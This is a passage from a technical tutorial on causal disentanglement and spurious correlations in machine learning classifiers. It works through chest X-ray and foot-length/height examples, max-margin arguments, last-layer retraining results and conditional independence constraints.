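The second error is 5.6 times the first at a training correlation of 0.8 and more than 20 times at 0.95. On new data with the same correlation as the training data, the second error would be only about twice the first, so a test on patients from the same hospital would not reveal most of the problem. With a disentangled encoder, people can avoid this extra error by dropping the latent for sex, but with (e + s, e − s), dropping either latent loses information about fluid.

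### Why separated latents are not enough

The classifier may use sex even if the encoder is disentangled, there is no noise, and the latent for fluid is enough to classify every training image correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin classifiers, which place the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier as training continues. Scaling up those weights always improves the fit, so no set of weights maximizes the likelihood and the invariance to mixing no longer holds.

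In the following made-up example, the fluid latent is positive for patients with effusion and negative for those without. Most patients fit the correlation, and the few exceptions happen to be clear cases. The last two columns give each patient's distance from the boundary for a classifier that uses only fluid and for one with equal weights on fluid and sex.

| Patient | Fluid latent | Sex latent | Distance, fluid only | Distance, equal weights |
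|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with effusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman without effusion | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman with effusion | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man without effusion | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both classifiers are right about everyone in the table, but equal weights give the largest possible margin. The max-margin classifier fails on a woman with a small effusion, whose fluid latent is 0.5. It adds 0.5 and −1, gets a negative total and misses the effusion, which the fluid-only classifier detects.

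The general proof starts from the best classifier that uses only the right latents, z_c. Its weights w are scaled so that the nearest examples have a score of 1. The proof then tilts the classifier slightly towards the non-causal latents z_n without changing the overall length of the weights:

α (w · z_c) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (u · z_n)

Here α is just below 1 and u is a vector of length 1. The nearest examples lose 1 − α from the first term. If the non-causal latents point towards the correct label for all of these examples, the second term raises their scores by an amount proportional to √(1 − α²). For the patients in the table, α = 0.99 means a loss of 0.01 and a gain of 0.14. As α approaches 1, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so a small enough tilt raises the scores of the nearest examples. The tilt may lower the scores of examples farther away, but these were already above 1 and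 stay above it if the tilt is small. The tilted classifier therefore has a larger margin, so the one that ignores sex cannot be the max-margin classifier.

The argument depends on the hardest cases, not on the overall strength of the correlation. Kumar and colleagues show that when only one latent carries the right information, a max-margin classifier uses the non-causal latents only if they favour the correct label for all the examples nearest the decision boundary. Adding one woman with an effusion and a fluid latent of 1 to the table would reduce the weight on sex to zero. Some of the women with effusion in the X-ray training set probably have small effusions, so a classifier trained on it may rely only weakly on sex.

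There is also doubt about how much margins matter in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that classifiers on real image and text features approach the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and that margin size poorly predicted accuracy on individual groups. The theorem proves that disentangled latents are not sufficient, but its mechanism probably isn't the main reason trained classifiers use spurious correlations.

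Disentangled latents make this problem easier to correct, because a penalty can apply to the weight on sex without affecting the weight on fluid. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) proposes estimating each factor's causal effect on the label and penalising its weights in inverse proportion to that effect. The paper proves that, with one causal and one non-causal factor, a strong enough penalty favours the classifier that uses only the causal one. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as the causal factor has the larger estimated effect, but this is harder to ensure when the correlation is strong. In a synthetic text dataset with a hidden common cause, the non-causal attribute had no true effect. Two estimators put its effect at −0.01 and 0.06 when it was unrelated to the hidden cause, but at 0.67 and 0.70 when it matched the hidden cause in 99% of sentences.

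### Why training favours factors that are easy to learn

Gradient descent changes a neural network's weights in many small steps, and most training runs stop long before the weights settle. This gives an advantage to the factor that is easiest to learn. Disentanglement doesn't remove this advantage, because its definition allows the encoder to multiply each factor by any nonzero constant.

Suppose the fluid latent is 0.2 for patients with effusion and −0.2 for the rest, so it is always right but small. The sex latent is 1 or −1 and points to the correct label for 95% of the training patients. Code the label y as 1 or −1, and let p be the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. In logistic regression, the step for each weight is proportional to the average of

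(1 − p) · y · z

where z is the value of the latent. If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for everyone. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for fluid and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for sex, so the weight on sex grows 4.5 times as fast. Each unit of weight on sex also changes the classifier's total five times as much, so the contribution of sex to the total initially grows more than 20 times as fast.

The early lead then slows the learning of fluid. A classifier that has learned to use sex as well as possible, but nothing about fluid, gives the correct label a probability p of 95% for most patients and 5% for the exceptions. The average of 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, so fluid's weight now grows about a fifth as fast as it did at the start. With enough time the classifier would still learn to rely mainly on fluid, because only fluid predicts the exceptions correctly. If there were no exceptions,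 1 − p would approach zero for every patient, and fluid's weight would almost stop growing.

Deep networks also learn simple patterns more easily than complicated ones, a preference called simplicity bias. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examines this bias using images made of two halves, following an earlier design by Shah and colleagues. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to recognise. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The paper measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and non-causal factor the model handles worst.

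When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied on the top half alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the images, the networks also learned to recognise the bottom half well. This fits the calculation above, in which the classifier keeps learning the harder factor because of the exceptions.

Even the networks with 0% accuracy had often learned something about the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new logistic regression on the networks' latents, using images in which the halves were unrelated. The new classifier recognised the digits and clothes with high accuracy in the worst group, although the original classifier had ignored them. For cars and trucks, retraining worked well only if the original training set had included some exceptions to the correlation.

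### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network classifier is usually a linear classifier, and the layers before it serve as the encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues turned their test into a repair method. They train the whole network as usual, then keep the encoder fixed and replace the last layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which every group is equally common. They fit the new layer with a lasso-type penalty and average its weights over ten random balanced subsets.

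They tried this on four standard datasets. Waterbirds has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the photographs. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are more common when they do. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of particular demographic groups. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

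| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the classifier stops using a correlation that held in that data.

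In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the last layer unchanged and replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained with a 95% match between bird and background, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained without any mismatches. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They concluded that the low worst-group accuracy on the original images was due to the weights of the last layer rather than the features.

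The results show that these encoders preserved the information needed to recognise the birds. The encoders could still have been entangled, because a linear classifier can undo linear mixing. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which may have made their encoders unusually good.

Hill and colleagues later found that the balanced data matters more than the retraining. They fitted new last layers to held-out data with various mixtures of groups. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when it was better balanced. They also found that some versions of the method that seem to work without group labels balance the data indirectly. One of them, for instance, gives more weight to examples that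 the original classifier got wrong.

### When retraining the last layer is not enough

A new last layer can only use what the encoder provides. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied how a network trained on ImageNet represents birds and backgrounds. They kept the encoder fixed and fitted linear classifiers to its 2,048 latents, using the unbalanced Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 latents that responded most to the bird raised it to 67.7%, so some latents were more specific to the background than others. Accuracy was still far below the 82.9% of classifiers trained on data with half land and half water backgrounds.

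They then trained a linear map that splits the latents into three blocks, for the bird, the background and everything else. This step used background labels and a version of the training set in which all groups were equally common. A classifier on the bird block reached 78.7%, and keeping only the 20 directions in which that block varied most raised this to 81.7%. Much of the mixing was therefore linear, and separating the factors helped because they could then train the classifier without the background block.

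Worst-group accuracy was about six points higher when the classifier received all three blocks than when it received the original latents, although the invariance result would predict no change. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the map may have lost some information about the background. Another possible reason is that the classifier had no single best set of weights, because there were 2,048 latents and only 4,795 training images.

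Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace some of the mixing to global average pooling in convolutional networks. Before the last layer, such a network has a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Global average pooling replaces each map with its average. If a map responds to a digit at the top of the image and to a truck at the bottom, averaging combines the two responses into one number. This resembles the example in which a classifier receives only f₁ + f₂.

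To measure the effect, Chew and Wang replaced one half of a two-part image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. They did this for each half and calculated the share of the total change that came from the half that determines the label. This share was 95.6% for a network trained without a spurious correlation.

| Network trained with the spurious correlation | Share of the change due to the correct half |
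|---|---|
| No retraining | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| New last layer and one extra layer | 83.0% |
| New last layer and retrained final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer and attention pooling | 95.2% |

Chew and Wang propose attention pooling, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small module calculates the weights separately for each image, so it can ignore the positions that show the digit. They train this module together with the new last layer on balanced data. Retraining the final convolutional layer changes more parameters but helps less, so the benefit doesn't come simply from adjusting more parameters.

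The gains in accuracy are smaller. The next table gives accuracy on images that go against the spurious correlation. The networks started from random weights, unlike the pretrained ones in the earlier studies.

| | No retraining | New last layer | New last layer and attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part images | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
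| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Changing the encoder's pooling step to attention pooling adds 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points to what a new last layer achieves. Most of the improvement on all six datasets therefore comes from correcting the classifier.

Chew and Wang attribute the limits of last-layer retraining to a trade-off in which the classifier must either keep a mixed latent, including its spurious part, or drop it and lose the useful part too. This explanation is incomplete because the network has 512 pooled latents, and a linear classifier can combine several mixed latents so that their spurious parts cancel. The classifier may have failed to do this because averaging destroyed some of the information it needed, or because the balanced dataset was too small to find the right combination. The experiments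 don't distinguish between these explanations.

Attention pooling also needs the two factors to appear in different places. It did no better than an ordinary new last layer on images of coloured digits, where colour is the non-causal factor and covers the same pixels as the shape. Chest X-rays may also be difficult, since breast tissue can overlap the lower part of the lungs, where fluid tends to collect.

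## How does causal disentanglement differ from statistical independence?

Two latents are statistically independent in a given set of data if knowing the value of one doesn't help you predict the other. Causal disentanglement concerns how each latent changes when someone changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. When the true factors are independent, an encoder's latents can be both independent and causally disentangled. When the factors are correlated, latents that represent them accurately must be correlated too, so independence is the wrong goal.

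### What forced independence costs

Having labels for every factor does not remove the conflict. Funke and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 3.1, which concerns two factors s₁ and s₂ with a finite number of values and their latents z₁ and z₂. I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, and H(s) is the entropy of s, the amount of information needed to specify it. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then

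I(zₖ; sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one k

In words, if the factors share information and their latents share none, at least one latent has lost information about its own factor.

To see why, suppose neither latent has lost any information. Then z₁ determines s₁ and z₂ determines s₂. Functions of independent variables are independent, so s₁ and s₂ would share no information, which contradicts the assumption that they do. Funke and colleagues reach the same contradiction with a longer proof that expands the information common to all four variables in two ways.

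A similar argument gives the size of the loss. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, the amounts of information they carry about the pair (s₁, s₂) cannot add up to more than the entropy of the pair. Therefore

I(z₁; s₁) + I(z₂; s₂) ≤ H(s₁) + H(s₂) − I(s₁; s₂)

Independent latent blocks together lose at least as much information about their factors as the factors share. In the X-ray training set, effusion and sex each have an entropy of 1 bit and share 0.71 bits. Independent blocks would therefore lose at least 0.71 of the 2 bits. If the effusion block kept its full bit, the sex block could keep at most 0.29 bits.

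The Gaussian example with a training correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.1 shows what this does to predictions. The observations x₁ and x₂ have variance 1.1 and covariance 0.8. Gaussian variables are independent if they are uncorrelated, so the encoder can whiten the observations:

u₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √3.8

u₂ = (x₁ − x₂) / √0.6

Any rotation of u₁ and u₂ is also independent. The one with the best predictions overall is

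z₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

z₂ = (u₁ − u₂) / √2

The covariance of s₁ with u₁ is 1.8/√3.8 = 0.923, and with u₂ it is 0.2/√0.6 = 0.258. Its covariance with z₁ is therefore (0.923 + 0.258)/√2 = 0.836. Both s₁ and z₁ have variance 1, so the share of variance explained is 0.836², or 69.8%. An encoder trained without the constraint explains 91.9%.

The prediction is 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂, where the negative weight cancels the correlation between the latents. If the latents have correlation r when the predictor is used, the variance of the error is about 0.350 − 0.060r. The share of variance explained therefore falls to 65.0% when the latents are uncorrelated and to 60.1% when their correlation reverses.

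Independent latents would perform poorly even without noise. They would explain only 80% of the variance in training and 44% at a correlation of zero, whereas an unconstrained encoder would predict both factors perfectly.

Another rotation also gives independent latents and keeps the estimate of s₁ at 91.9%, while the estimate of s₂ drops to 24.7%. This rotation doesn't remove the spurious dependence even for someone who cares only about s₁, because its estimate of s₁ is the plain supervised one, 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, which still relies on the wrong observation, x₂.

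### Independence once a factor is known

Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, but much of this link disappears among countries of similar wealth. Likewise, two latents may be correlated across the whole data set, as long as the correlation disappears once either factor is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

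This fits the common-cause graph, where the only path from z₁ to z₂ runs through s₁, the common cause and s₂, and fixing s₁ or s₂ blocks it. If z₂ determines s₂, independence of z₁ and z₂ given s₁ also implies that z₁ has no leakage, since z₁ contains no information about s₂ beyond what s₁ provides.

In the Gaussian example, these two conditions are enough to separate the factors. Let the latents be z₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and z₂ = kx₁ + mx₂. Once s₁ is known, x₁ varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1. The variance of x₂ is 1 − 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.46, and the two observations are uncorrelated. With s₂ known, the two variances swap. The latents are conditionally independent only if

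0.1ak + 0.46bm = 0

0.46ak + 0.1bm = 0

The only solution is ak = bm = 0. Each latent then depends on a different observation, unless one latent is always zero, which the supervised loss rules out. That loss also fixes the order of the latents, so z₁ is proportional to x₁. The best prediction of s₁ is then x₁/1.1, the predictor from the earlier example that explains 90.9% of the variance at every correlation.

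The paper gives an identity matrix as the solution, which would mean predicting s₁ by x₁ itself. This prediction omits the shrinkage by 1/1.1 and would explain 90.0%, so the matrix describes the encoder without the final readout.

| Constraint on the latents | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
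| Independent given either factor | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Enforcing conditional independence lowers performance in training by one percentage point. The unconstrained encoder is better as long as the correlation in deployment stays above about 0.61, so the constraint is worth using only if the correlation might weaken considerably.

The same trade-off appears in their experiment on celebrity photographs, where the correlation between being a man and smiling was also 0.8 in the training data. The table gives each group's error rate on photographs with the same correlation.

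| Constraint on the latents | Unsmiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Unsmiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Independent | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Independent given either factor | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If men and women are equally common, and so are smiling and unsmiling faces, the average error in training conditions is about 8% without a constraint, 25% with independence and 10% with conditional independence. If all four groups were the same size, the averages would be about 23%, 22% and 16%. Forcing independence makes the common groups harder to classify, as expected from the Gaussian weights. With factors coded +1 and −1, the total 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ has a size of 0.61 when the two factors agree and 1.53 when they differ. Conditional independence does not close the gap between common and rare groups, so the trained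 encoder probably still leaks information between the factors, although unsmiling men may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

Independence given the label is also too strict a test when labels are coarse. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, and the labels record only whether each is above or below average. Among people who are above average on one measurement, the two still have a correlation of 0.63. Accurate latents would therefore fail the test, and an encoder trained to pass it would have to discard real detail. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) extends the causal model to this case by adding a "mode" variable for the variation within one value of an attribute, and allowing confounders to link that mode to the other attributes. In the X-ray example, the mode could be the size of the effusion, if men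 with effusion tended to have more fluid than women with effusion.

### The causal definition, applied to feet and height

Conditional independence still describes frequencies in the data, while the causal definitions start from how the data was generated. For example, Träuble and colleagues name age and sex as possible common causes of the foot length and body height of people in photographs. We assume for now that neither measurement affects the other.

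Suter and colleagues call a causal process disentangled if it follows the common-cause graph, which they write as equations:

C ← N_C

Gᵢ ← fᵢ(C, Nᵢ) for each factor i

X ← g(G, N_X)

C stands for the confounders, here age and sex. Each factor Gᵢ depends on some or all of the confounders and on its own noise, and the image X depends on the factors and some further noise. All the noise terms are independent of one another. No factor appears in the equation for another factor, so lengthening someone's feet would not change their height. Among people of the same age and sex, foot length and height are independent.

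This definition describes the world, not the encoder. For the encoder, Suter and colleagues ask how far a latent moves when someone intervenes on a factor it should ignore. For the foot latent z, the measure is the distance between

E[z | do(foot = a)] and E[z | do(foot = a, height = b)]

where E stands for the average. Measure both factors in standard deviations from the mean. A latent equal to foot length has the average a in both cases, so the distance is zero. A "size" latent equal to foot length plus height has the averages a and a + b, so it fails. The definition allows several latents for one factor, since an angle, for example, may be easier to represent by its sine and cosine.

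Statistically independent latents can fail badly on this measure. Suppose an encoder's two latents are a person's foot length and their height percentile among people with the same foot length. The percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 100 at every foot length, so the latents are independent. Now suppose a person of average height and foot length has their feet lengthened by one standard deviation while their height stays the same. If height and foot length are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, the person's percentile falls from 50 to 9, so intervening on foot length alone changes both latents.

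In *C-Disentanglement*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) conclude that neither causal disentanglement nor statistical independence implies the other when confounders exist. They propose conditioning on the confounder instead of on the factors. In their fruit data set, the type of fruit links colour, shape and size, so they require the latents to be independent within each type. For foot length and height, the latents would have to be independent among people of the same age and sex. The method needs labels for the confounders but not for the factors, and it works only as well as those labels are complete. If they include sex but not age, foot length and height remain correlated among boys of different ages, and the constraint still pushes the encoder to mix them.

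Even with complete labels, the constraint may not separate foot length from height. If the two have equal variance within every group, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated within every group, so in the Gaussian case they satisfy the constraint too. Conditioning on each factor avoids this in the earlier example because the ratio of variances differs between the two conditions, at 0.1 to 0.46 in one and 0.46 to 0.1 in the other.

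### A sign that shows up in ordinary data

Interventions on people's feet are not available. Wang and Jordan therefore look for a consequence of causal disentanglement that anyone can check in observational data. They adopt the process of Suter and colleagues and call a representation disentangled if its latents are the factors in such a process. For every latent j, setting the others must leave its distribution unchanged:

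P(zⱼ | do(z₋ⱼ)) = P(zⱼ)

where z₋ⱼ stands for all latents except zⱼ. Nobody can estimate the left-hand side from the data alone, because the confounders are unobserved. But Wang and Jordan prove that, under one condition, disentangled latents have independent support: the set of values one latent can take does not depend on the values of the others. In a scatter plot of two such latents with limited ranges, the points fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, although most of them may lie near its diagonal.

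The condition is that confounders make values more or less likely but never rule any out. For two latents and a confounder with a finite number of values,

p(z₁, z₂) = Σ_c p(c) · p(z₁ | c) · p(z₂ | c)

If z₁ and z₂ are each possible on their own, the condition makes every term on the right positive, so the combination is possible too.

Foot length and height pass this test only in some data sets. Among adults, a very tall person with very small feet is rare but possible. If the photographs include toddlers, age rules out some combinations, since no toddler is 180 cm tall and no healthy adult has feet 12 cm long. The scatter plot then has empty corners, and the correct latents fail the test. Wang and Jordan give a similar warning about skin colour and detailed genetic information.

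The test can reject a representation but cannot confirm one. The height percentile passes because statistical independence implies independent support. The next table compares three encoders on data from adults, assuming that both measurements have limited ranges, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8.

| Latents | Independent | Independent given either factor | Respond separately to interventions | Independent support |
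|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot length; height | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foot length; height percentile for that foot length | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sum; difference | Nearly | No | No | No |

The sum and the difference fail because the range of each depends on the value of the other. If both measurements run from 0 to 1, a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0, while a sum of 1 allows any difference from −1 to 1. Independent support is therefore most useful against linear mixing of latents with limited ranges, where it can detect a rotation that leaves the latents uncorrelated. It cannot detect a rotation of latents with unlimited ranges, such as the exact Gaussians in the earlier example, because every combination of values remains possible. It can also reject a harmless encoding. The sine and cosine of an angle always lie on a circle, so they fail the test as two separate latents even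 if they describe only that angle.

Roth and colleagues arrived at the same criterion independently, without any causal assumptions. They wanted a weaker requirement than statistical independence, reasoning that a cow on sand is unlikely but not impossible. They also relaxed the criterion to pairs of latents, because no realistic data set contains every combination of many factors. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but each pair of factors has only a hundred.

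Other researchers define factors by what they do to the observation, and place few restrictions on how the factors are distributed. Simon and colleagues do this in their work on perpendicular effects, as does *Mechanistic Independence* (2025). *Mechanistic Independence* assumes that, from any point in the data, each factor could vary at least a little without the others. This is a weaker assumption than independent support, since a diagonal band of foot lengths and heights would satisfy it even if the corners on either side of it were empty. But the approach also depends on assumptions about how images form.

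### A non-spurious latent is a different thing

An encoder can be disentangled and still contain a latent that a classifier should ignore. Wang and Jordan therefore define non-spuriousness separately, through the label. Let Y(Z = z) be the label an example would have had if someone had set its representation Z to z. The non-spuriousness of the value z for the label y is

P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

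This is the probability of sufficiency: among examples with neither the feature nor the label, how often would adding the feature produce the label? Adding a dog's face to a photograph without a dog produces the label "dog", while adding grass does not. A matching probability of necessity measures efficiency, meaning the absence of redundant features:

P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

Suppose annotators label everyone above a certain height "tall". For a short person, raising the height latent above the threshold changes the label, but no change to the foot-length latent does. Only foot length is therefore spurious for this label, although a disentangled encoder represents both.

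Wang and Jordan use a simulation with two binary features to show that correlation need not distort this measure. The label copies Z₁ with 20% errors, and Z₂ is a noisy copy of Z₁. Changing Z₁ from 0 to 1 while holding Z₂ fixed raises the probability that the label is 1 from 20% to 80%. Changing Z₂ while holding Z₁ fixed has no effect on that probability, however closely the two features agree.

The definition has limits for correlation shifts. Many different images have the same value of a latent, so "setting" the latent means averaging over them, and the average depends on the population. For example, if most dog photographs without a visible face show a dog looking away, annotators still label them "dog", so the face is not necessary for the label. The face becomes necessary in a dataset where photographs without a dog's face contain no dog. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that a high score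 therefore does not guarantee good predictions after a shift. The definition also requires the image to cause the label, so it does not directly fit effusion labels that come from a laboratory test.

### When one factor causes another

If we instead assume that growing taller makes feet longer, setting someone's height changes the distribution of their foot length, so the process is no longer disentangled in the sense of Suter and colleagues. Wang and Jordan's equation also fails for the correct latents, because setting the height latent should change the foot latent.

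The requirement that each latent follow its own factor still makes sense, but only when the other factors are held fixed. Changing height should leave the foot latent unchanged if foot length is fixed, but should change both latents if foot length is free to change with height. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studies factors that cause one another, with a known causal graph and training data that include interventions on some of the factors. Statistical independence is the right requirement for some of these data. When someone intervenes to set foot length, height no longer influences it, so the two latents should be independent in those examples, though not in the passively collected ones.

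The correct latents are also conditionally independent given either factor in this case, since conditioning on height or foot length still blocks the path between the latents. But enforcing this independence may discard useful information. In the Gaussian example, with height as s₁ and foot length as s₂, suppose foot length equals 0.8 times height plus other influences with variance 0.36. If a new population has half or twice the variance in height, but height affects feet in the same way, the plain supervised estimate of foot length has an error variance of 0.081 in both cases, as in training. The estimate that ignores the height observation has error variances of 0.088 and 0.096, respectively. If instead someone sets foot length from outside, with the same variance as before, the supervised estimate does worse, with an error variance of 0.124 compared with 0.091 for the estimate that ignores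 height.

### Which definition fits which use

There is little reason to avoid entangled latents when compressing images or generating new ones from the same population. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for wanting more than a good fit to the training data: latents should remain meaningful in other populations, people may want to change one factor of an image without changing the others, and decisions about people should not depend on protected attributes.

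Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, criticise the robustness score that Suter and colleagues built on their definition, because one latent can encode two highly correlated factors without a penalty. Reddy and colleagues ask for a separate set of latents for each factor, and for a decoder that changes only the background when the background latents change. This suits image editing better than a criterion for the encoder alone, because changing one factor of an image also depends on the decoder.

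Conditional independence is the most practical of these definitions for a classifier that must keep working when correlations shift, provided that both factors have detailed enough labels. Funke and colleagues stress that people must decide beforehand which correlations the model should not use. Sometimes that is a causal judgement, as with sex and effusion in the X-ray training set. In questions of fairness it may be an ethical one, and people may refuse to use a protected attribute even if its correlation with the label is stable. Without labels, testing for independent support can expose some entangled encoders. If an encoder passes, we still need evidence from interventions, or assumptions about how the images arose, to call it causally disentangled.

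## Why should causal disentanglement stop the leak, and what must be true for it to do so?

The case for causal disentanglement is an argument with four premises:

1. The encoder recovers the causal factors separately, each in its own block of latents.
2. The classifier reads only the block for the factor that determines the label.
3. The mechanism that links this factor to the label stays the same.
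4. Between training and use, only the correlation between this factor and the others changes.

Conclusion: the classifier's error does not change with the correlation.

To check this on chest X-rays, suppose that annotators label an image "effusion" or "healthy" from the amount of fluid alone. Let z be the effusion block, y the label and h(z) the classifier's prediction. The error rate is the sum of

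p(z) · p(y | z)

over all combinations of z and y for which h(z) differs from y. A disentangled block depends only on fluid, so p(z) stays the same if the distribution of fluid does. The fixed mechanism keeps p(y | z) the same. Patient sex does not appear in the formula, so the error rate is the same whether sex and effusion go together, are unrelated or have the opposite correlation.

The premises imply that the error is the same at every correlation, but not that it is low. Predicting by coin toss, for example, also gives a constant error. Whether an encoder can recover the factors from data is a separate question, and even if one can, the other premises may fail.

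### Where the argument comes from

The premise that the mechanism is fixed applies Schölkopf and colleagues' principle of independent causal mechanisms to the step from fluid to label. A change in who visits a hospital should not change how the label depends on the fluid.

The link between fixed mechanisms and stable predictions comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method takes data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for sets of features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. Under certain conditions, the features that belong to every such set are direct causes of the label. The method therefore infers causes from stable predictions,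 and the argument for disentanglement reverses that inference by starting from known causes.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to an encoder followed by a classifier. It proves that if the encoder's output depends only on the causal factor and keeps all the information that factor carries about the label, a classifier that is optimal in every training environment is optimal in all other environments. This is a stronger conclusion than a constant error, and it needs two more assumptions. The training data must cover every value of the causal factor, since training only on large effusions provides no evidence about small ones. And if two values of the factor can produce the same image, the label must have the same probability under both. Images too blurred to distinguish a small effusion from healthy lungs would violate this second assumption.

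### A classifier that can read every block

Suppose a disentangled encoder has one latent for visible fluid and another for patient sex. The fluid latent matches the true diagnosis for 90% of patients, regardless of sex or diagnosis. The next table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in training, and of the same classifier after the correlation changes.

| Classifier reads | Training correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
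|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid latent only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both latents | 95% | 50% | 5% |

The second classifier makes no use of fluid. Visible fluid multiplies the odds of effusion by 9, but a woman in the training set starts with odds of 1 to 19, so "healthy" remains the better guess for her. Both rows use the same encoder. The first classifier is protected because someone chose to withhold the sex latent, a choice that disentanglement makes possible but doesn't guarantee. Withholding it lowers accuracy by five percentage points for as long as the training correlation lasts. Trained classifiers can also use a separated spurious latent for reasons unrelated to noise, such as a wider margin or faster learning.

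### A causal factor measured with noise

If the fluid latent were right for 99% of patients, the most accurate classifier would make the same decisions with or without the sex latent. The assumption that the classifier uses only the causal block therefore matters most when the causal factor is hard to measure.

Noise also increases the training accuracy lost by meeting that premise. In the Gaussian example with a noise variance of 0.1, ignoring the other observation reduced explained variance in training by one percentage point. With a noise variance of 1, the reduction is 9.5 points, because the estimate from one observation explains only 50%. The estimate from both observations then remains better until the correlation falls below 0.46, compared with 0.61 in the less noisy case. When the causal factor is measured less accurately, the shift must therefore be larger before ignoring the other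 factor improves prediction.

In these examples, the noise doesn't depend on the other factor. When it does, the error can change with the correlation even if the classifier uses only the fluid block. Suppose breast tissue sometimes looks like fluid, so the classifier wrongly flags 20% of healthy women but misses only 5% of women with effusion. For men, both error rates are 10%. On the training mix of patients, the overall error is 14.6%. If the correlation reverses, most women have effusion and the error falls to 7.9%. If the women's two rates were swapped, the error would instead rise from 7.9% to 14.6%. The first premise fails here because the encoder's reading for a given amount of fluid still depends on sex.

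### A label that causes the image features

When the label comes from a laboratory test, the arrow runs from disease to image. The image then contains effects of the disease, and a rule to use only causes of the label would leave the classifier with nothing to read. The argument still works if we restate the premise about the mechanism: the distribution of the effusion block given the disease, p(z | y), must stay fixed. The error rate is now the sum over y and s of

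p(y) · p(s | y) · P(wrong prediction | y, s)

where s is patient sex. If the block contains no information about sex once we know the disease, the last term is the same for men and women. The terms p(s | y) then add up to 1 for each y, and the correlation drops out. This is the reason for requiring latents to be independent of the other factor given the label, as Funke and colleagues do.

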